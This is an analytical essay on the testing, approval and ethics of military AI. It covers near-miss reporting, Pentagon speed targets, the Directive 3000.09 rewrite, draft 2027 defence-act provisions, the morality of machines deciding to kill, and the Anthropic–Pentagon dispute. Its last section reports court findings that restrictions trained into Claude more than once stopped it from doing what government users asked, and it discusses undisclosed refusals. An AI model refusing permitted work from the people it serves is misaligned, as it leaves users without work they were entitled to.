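A *near miss* is a mistake that someone or something stopped in time, such as a false identification that the operator overruled. It can reveal the same fault as a fatal accident without anyone dying, so armies have good reason to collect reports of near misses. However, crews may see little point in reporting an attack that never happened.

Suppose ten brigades each fly 100 searches a month over farmland. At 0.02 false identifications per search, each brigade has about two a month. If operators call off half of the resulting attacks, each brigade has about one attack on a harmless vehicle and one near miss a month. A brigade that records only attacks would have about one case a month, too few to show a pattern. A shared record of all ten brigades' attacks and near misses would have about 20 cases a month, and if 12 of them involved the same model of combine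 harvester, somebody would probably notice.

The record must also include the number of searches. Twenty mistakes in 1,000 searches match the tested rate, but 20 in 200 would be five times that rate. Comparisons between brigades can also mislead, since a brigade that reports many near misses may be more honest than the others. If headquarters responded by taking away its drones, the other brigades would soon stop reporting.

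According to the Arms Control Association, the draft defence bill that the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would create a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be an improvement, but somebody must also have the duty to read the reports and the power to suspend an approval. The 2023 directive requires monitoring, but has no rule that an incident suspends an approval or triggers a new senior review. Since every drone runs the same software, one confirmed fault is a reason to restrict the whole fleet until engineers know when it occurs.

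### The dispute over speed

In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy required the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress has written into law, but the senior review in Directive 3000.09 may have less protection because the directive is only departmental policy.

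The government argues that slow approval leads to deaths. The White House memorandum says that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce civilian harm, and that earlier administrations held it back with undue bureaucracy while rivals went ahead. Counter-drone weapons are probably the best example, because troops who lack them are exposed to attack every day. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten the historically long approval process for these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

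Delaying approval can lead to more deaths. In the earlier example of 100 searches a month, foot patrols lose three soldiers and kill 0.1 farmers on average, while the drone kills two farmers. If the army keeps using patrols for three months while it runs more tests, 9.3 people will die on average, compared with six if it uses the drone at once.

But suppose the drone might have an undiscovered flaw that makes it ten times as dangerous, and that the tests would reveal it. With the flaw, three months of use would kill 60 farmers. Waiting would then lead to fewer deaths on average if the chance of such a flaw is above about 6%. If the army would notice the flaw after a month of use and go back to patrols, that threshold rises to about 16%. Good monitoring can therefore justify faster fielding, but not if the army drops the monitoring along with the tests. The calculation also leaves out the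 shift of risk from soldiers to farmers, so it cannot settle the question by itself.

Critics reply that untested systems may not help troops even if they arrive sooner. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon's removal of barriers was long overdue, but they object that it did not build enough capacity to test what it now adopts so quickly. Operators may trust an untested model too much because its output sounds confident and includes precise coordinates, then stop using it after seeing it fail in ways nobody predicted. During the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air defense system was trusted too much and then fell into disuse.

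Kane and Chaudhry also cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the wide range suggests that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular task.

Thirty days may be long enough to test a new model for one narrow use. To show that the planning agent's error rate is below one in 100, the staff need 299 complete orders without an error. An officer who takes two hours to judge each order would need about 600 hours, so four officers could finish in a month. Testing 20 different uses in the same month would take about 70 officers. In May 2026 the department increased the number of companies that can supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Testing a new model from each of them for all 20 uses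 in a month would take about 570 officers. Whether the department can meet the 30-day target therefore depends mostly on how many staff it has and how many uses it tries to approve at once.

The planned cuts to DOT&E are hard to reconcile with the push for speed. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the directive, DOT&E sets standards for operational tests, evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and directs retesting after changes. With fewer people to do this work, either reviews will take longer or officials will approve systems on weaker evidence.

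The June memorandum promises rigorous testing, but Kane and Chaudhry object that it names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to that work. The first objection is slightly too harsh, since the memorandum requires the defence secretary (through the head of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days. It also calls for an AI test range, but only if money is available. Faster approvals would not remove every delay. The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

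### The rewritten directive and the 2027 defence act

The same memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and their allies. Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

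There was no public sign of a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have finished one without announcing it, but the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

Some outside experts want the rewrite to change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the senior review could cover the planning agent if the agent chose targets and sent orders directly to the drones. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

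Congress may settle some of these questions itself. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would put a review process into law, which would place it beyond the reach of a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements. The draft largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from two senior Democratic senators. That bill differs from the directive in several ways:

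- **Fewer approvers.** The under secretary for research and engineering would approve each system alone before development, and after consulting the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to block a weapon.
- **An expiry date.** Each approval would last three years, and would also cover substantially similar variants.
- **Wider coverage.** The review would apply to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. But the bill also exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons, so the position of the planning agent is unclear.
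- **An exception for unsupervised weapons.** The secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object.

An expiry date is useful because it forces someone to re-examine a system that appears to be working. But three years is a long time for software. If a system is updated monthly, and each update has the 5% chance used earlier of introducing a serious fault that nobody tests for, the chance of at least one such fault in three years is 84%. The bill also requires retesting after changes, and that requirement would probably prevent more harm than the expiry date.

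The exception could apply to the drone's third mode, in which it flies without a radio link. While the link works, a supervised drone with the same software will make fewer mistaken attacks, because its operator can stop some of them. The secretary could therefore make the required finding only for places where a supervised drone would probably lose its link or could not do the job.

The House version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own six days later.

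The act does not appear to have become law by early December. Both committees were still receiving appeals about it in October, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In November, a summary of the Senate's defence spending bill, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the act by its Senate bill number. POGO has described it as "almost done". Until the act passes, the incident repository and the statutory review remain proposals, either of which negotiators could drop.

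The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and operate drones. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and officials want it to begin work by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials plan to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, they expect the secretary to delegate whatever powers are already available.

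The 2023 directive makes the armed services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for testing, training and monitoring. If the new command receives similar powers to develop and buy weapons, the rewritten directive will need to give it the same responsibilities. The directive should also leave the decision to suspend an approval with someone outside the command, because the command's leaders will be under pressure to show how many drones they have put into service.

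## Whether knowing a system's limits makes its use more ethical

Launching the drone could be wrong even if it has its approvals, the farmland holds only 20 harmless vehicles, and the commander has read the page of limits. A *technical limit* marks the conditions in which a system stops performing acceptably, such as ploughed fields. A *legal limit* marks what the law forbids, such as a disproportionate attack. An *ethical limit* rules out a use that would be wrong even if it were reliable and lawful.

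Engineers can sometimes remove a technical limit by improving the system, but legislators can write an ethical limit into law. The Senate committee's draft defence act would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association. The ban would apply however low the system's error rate was. The committee left out Senator Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still help choose what a nuclear weapon would hit.

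### Whether a machine should ever decide to kill

Some people would extend the ban to every decision to kill. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's 2012 argument that a lethal decision is legitimate only if the person making it has time to deliberate, is trained and well informed, and answers for the result. A related argument, based on dignity, is that killing someone is so serious that a person should first weigh the reasons for it, and software that scores pictures cannot weigh reasons or show mercy. If that is right, using even a drone that never made a mistake would wrong the people it killed.

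Opponents look mainly at the results. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, think a state may be justified in developing such weapons, partly because AI might reduce civilian casualties. If a drone killed one civilian where artillery would have killed five, using artillery instead would kill four more. Opponents can add that artillery crews often fire at a map square without knowing who is in it, so nobody deliberates about each person they kill either.

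The argument about lives is not decisive, because most people accept some rules that result in more deaths. Surgeons may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The comparison with artillery is harder to answer. A commander who launches the drone does decide to attack any armoured vehicle in a particular square for the next hour. The dignity argument is therefore weaker against this drone than against one that hunts armed people across a province for a month, where the human decision is much vaguer.

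The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people makes a similar distinction between targeting people and targeting objects. But armoured vehicles have crews, and if dignity requires a human decision about each death, it requires one about the crew's deaths too. The distinction is easier to defend on the grounds that software may fail to detect when people are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. That is a concern about reliability, though, which better software might resolve.

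Test results cannot settle the disagreement over whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Knowing a drone's limits might make its use more ethical to people who accept some of these decisions, but to those who reject them all, it only makes the wrong more predictable.

### The argument from clear limits

The case that it does runs as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen.
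2. Stated limits make a system's failures foreseeable.
3. Commanders who know the limits can choose a system that suits the task, or use none.
4. So clear limits support ethical use.

The conclusion follows only with the added premise that most commanders will act on what they know. The existing premises show that informed commanders could avoid harm and would be to blame if they didn't, but not that they would avoid it.

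The premise about foreseeability is close to a standard view in ethics, which Devitt summarises as requiring that people decide freely, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and can reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who never read the page can still meet the last condition, because it requires only that they could have foreseen the attack on a tractor.

What a commander can foresee also depends on how often the system is used. The counter-case for the drone showed that a mistake is unlikely in one search over the farmland, but that at least one is more likely than not in 50. A general who orders 50 searches cannot know which farmer the drone will attack, but can foresee that it will probably attack one, and should have to justify that beforehand instead of calling it bad luck afterwards.

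Stated limits make failures foreseeable only if the limits are accurate. Davidovic and Regan want forces to field AI weapons gradually and within clearly defined operational envelopes, but they explain why those envelopes will be imperfect. Training data cannot fully represent a war, what counts as a new environment is often unclear, and operators may not notice that a system has left the conditions it can handle.

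A list of a system's limits can be useful even if it is incomplete, especially if a force forbids using the system in any condition the list does not expressly allow. Incident records would show how useful the list is. Suppose there were 190 mistakes in 9,500 searches inside the limits and 100 mistakes in 500 searches outside them. Most of the mistakes happened inside the limits, but the error rate was 2% there and 20% outside, so the limits did separate the safer searches from the more dangerous ones. If the two rates were about the same, the list would not help operators avoid mistakes.

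Commanders may not read about a system's limits, or may not have time to apply them. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that AI lets one person plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, work that once took 50 people two weeks (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike, compared with about four hours of one person's work before, assuming 40-hour weeks. In 14 seconds, software could check some limits, such as whether the map marks a field as ploughed, but not whether a refugee convoy had arrived since the last count.

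An army could test whether officers use the page by giving it to half of a group and the full manual to the other half, then comparing the missions they accept in an exercise. The exercise would reveal less about how officers act under real pressure. A commander may well send the drone over the village anyway if it is the only weapon within reach and friendly troops are under attack.

Devitt proposes making the hard decisions earlier, in an *advance control directive* modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Decision-makers would first get to know a system through trials and simulations, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. They would then authorise its future actions without time pressure. Devitt does not say what any particular directive should permit, and a directive,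 like a patient's, might not fit the situation that arises.

A directive would probably work better if a named senior officer had to record a reason whenever a unit exceeded the directive's limits. The army could then count the exceptions. If units exceeded the limits in 2% of searches in quiet months and 30% during an offensive, they would be following the limits mainly when it was easy to do so.

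Publishing a system's limits could help the enemy. If the enemy learns that a drone will not attack when anyone is within 50 metres of a vehicle, it may park its tanks beside houses, which endangers the people the rule was meant to protect. But the public doesn't need the exact figures that commanders do, so a state can describe how it tests its systems and which uses it rules out without publishing error rates.

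Some openness may make other countries' weapons safer. Davidovic and Regan warn that a state developing AI weapons may frighten its rivals into fielding their own without enough testing, and they recommend measures to build confidence between states. To test how much secrecy helps, an army could ask two teams to try to defeat the drone and show only one the page. If both teams did equally well after a month, the army would lose little by sharing more.

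A warning may also shift blame from the maker to the operator. A company could print "do not use near civilians" on every weapon it sells and then point to the label after each death. But the operator's responsibility does not necessarily reduce the maker's. Retraining cut the drone's mistakes about tractors from 200 to 2 per 1,000, so a maker who had printed a warning instead would share the blame for the farmers the drone killed. An army can check whether any mission in its war plans would comply with a warning, because if none would, the warning is only a disclaimer. It can also track how many of the listed faults the maker fixes.

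Even if commanders follow every limit, total harm could rise, because people use a weapon more when they feel they understand it. If knowing the limits halved the number of mistakes per search but commanders ordered three times as many searches, total mistakes would rise by half. The result could still be an improvement if the extra searches replaced artillery barrages.

### Three systems for one task near a village

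Suppose an armoured vehicle is hiding near a village, and in an hour a convoy of ambulances will pass within its range. There are 20 harmless vehicles in the fields and 200 in the village. The staff estimate an 80% chance that the armoured vehicle is in the fields, counting only land more than 540 metres from the houses. The drone needs that margin to allow for errors in position and camera angle. The fields are dry and unploughed. The commander wants at least a 95% chance that any vehicle attacked is the right one, and has three systems available.

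The drone can be there in minutes. If it searched both the fields and the village, it would make about 1.6 false identifications on average, nearly all in the village, and only about 36% of its identifications would be correct. If the commander confined it to the fields, 97% would be correct, even assuming the upper bound on its error rate and no help from the operator. That share would drop below 95% if the staff were less than 55% sure that the vehicle was in the fields. The drone also overlooks one bystander in five, so somebody has to check that nobody is working in the fields.

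**A remotely piloted aircraft** carries a camera and missiles, and its crew on the ground choose the target and fire. It takes 40 minutes to arrive and cannot attack without a radio link. The crew can also misidentify vehicles. If they hurried through all 220 harmless vehicles, recognised the armoured one nine times in ten and mistook five in every 1,000 harmless ones for it, only 45% of the vehicles they identified as armoured would be.

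A decision-support tool can search this morning's pictures, now eight hours old, and list the five vehicles most likely to be armoured, but it cannot attack anything. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the armoured vehicle is on the list. The crew could then spend four minutes on each vehicle in the 20 minutes they have. The harmless vehicles on the list would be hard to rule out, because the software picked them for looking like armour. If the crew took only a glance and mistook one in 20 of these for armour, 77% of their identifications of armour would be correct. If watching from several angles cut that error rate to one in 200, the figure would be 97%.

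| System | Main limits here | What a careful commander may do |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Too many mistakes in the village; may overlook bystanders | Let it attack in the fields only, if they are clear of people and the staff are at least 55% sure |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | Arrives late; cannot attack without a link; crew make mistakes when rushed | Send it to examine a few vehicles closely, including in the village |
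| Decision-support tool | Old pictures; may miss the vehicle | Use the list to decide where to look, never as sufficient reason to attack |

The best plan is probably to send the aircraft to check the tool's list and have the drone search the fields without permission to attack. If the enemy jams the aircraft's link, the commander could launch a second drone that is permitted to attack over the fields. In the village, even a correct identification might not justify an attack, because of the people nearby. If delaying the ambulances for an hour would do little harm, the commander should delay them before attacking anything.

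A commander who believes that machines must never choose whom to kill would not use the armed drone and would accept a longer delay. A commander who knew only that the drone finds nine in ten armoured vehicles and misidentifies one harmless vehicle in 1,000 might send it over the village straight away.

### Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The commander near the village has to work within limits that other people set. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute over who should set such limits. Judge Rita Lin recounted the dispute's history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

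Anthropic's terms for military users of its Claude model permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

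Anthropic gave different reasons for its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The studies in which a change of wording or language changed a model's advice on nuclear weapons make this claim plausible, although they tested advice and not the control of weapons. Better models and tests could remove this technical limit. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This limit is mostly ethical, since such surveillance could be lawful and work well. The company also told the court that dropping its essential restrictions would contradict its values, so it was not relying on reliability alone.

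The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments should decide how armed forces fight. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander in combat should not have to wait for a supplier to grant one. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

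An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's ethical limits but provides no evidence that a model works. The Pentagon's own testing rules still apply, but government lawyers have cast doubt on how much testing can show. They argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to the Associated Press (2026). If they are right, the department needs more information from suppliers about their models' limits. This would apply to other suppliers as well as Anthropic, since the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

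On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. As Lin pointed out, that law would treat the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, under two laws.

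The courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under one of the two laws. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

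The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic without waiting for the courts. It had stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because Claude was part of several systems, according to iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site citing the BBC. Sankar said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others had replaced Claude with no operational impact, as Stan reported. Palantir's Maven software had used Claude, so Sankar had a reason to play down any disruption. The replacement models also need their own tests.

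The two courts stressed different facts about control. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the company's two restrictions existed only in the contract. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, in which a health agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version.

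Both courts could be right, because a company with no access to a deployed model may still have trained it to refuse certain requests. An undisclosed refusal is much worse for a commander than a restriction in a contract, because staff can plan around the restriction. Testers can look for refusals beforehand by giving the model a few hundred realistic requests.

The dispute may also make suppliers less open. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had "never raised" the company's concerns. If companies conclude that they lose contracts by admitting weaknesses, they will have a reason to admit fewer, and commanders may discover those weaknesses while using the systems. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring every supplier to disclose technical limits and promising not to punish them for doing so.

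Elected legislators should set the ethical limits on what a state does with AI, though a company should remain free not to sell. Congress has made only a partial start. The Senate committee's draft includes a nuclear ban and some protection against domestic surveillance, but the Arms Control Association found the surveillance protection less specific than other Democratic senators' proposals.
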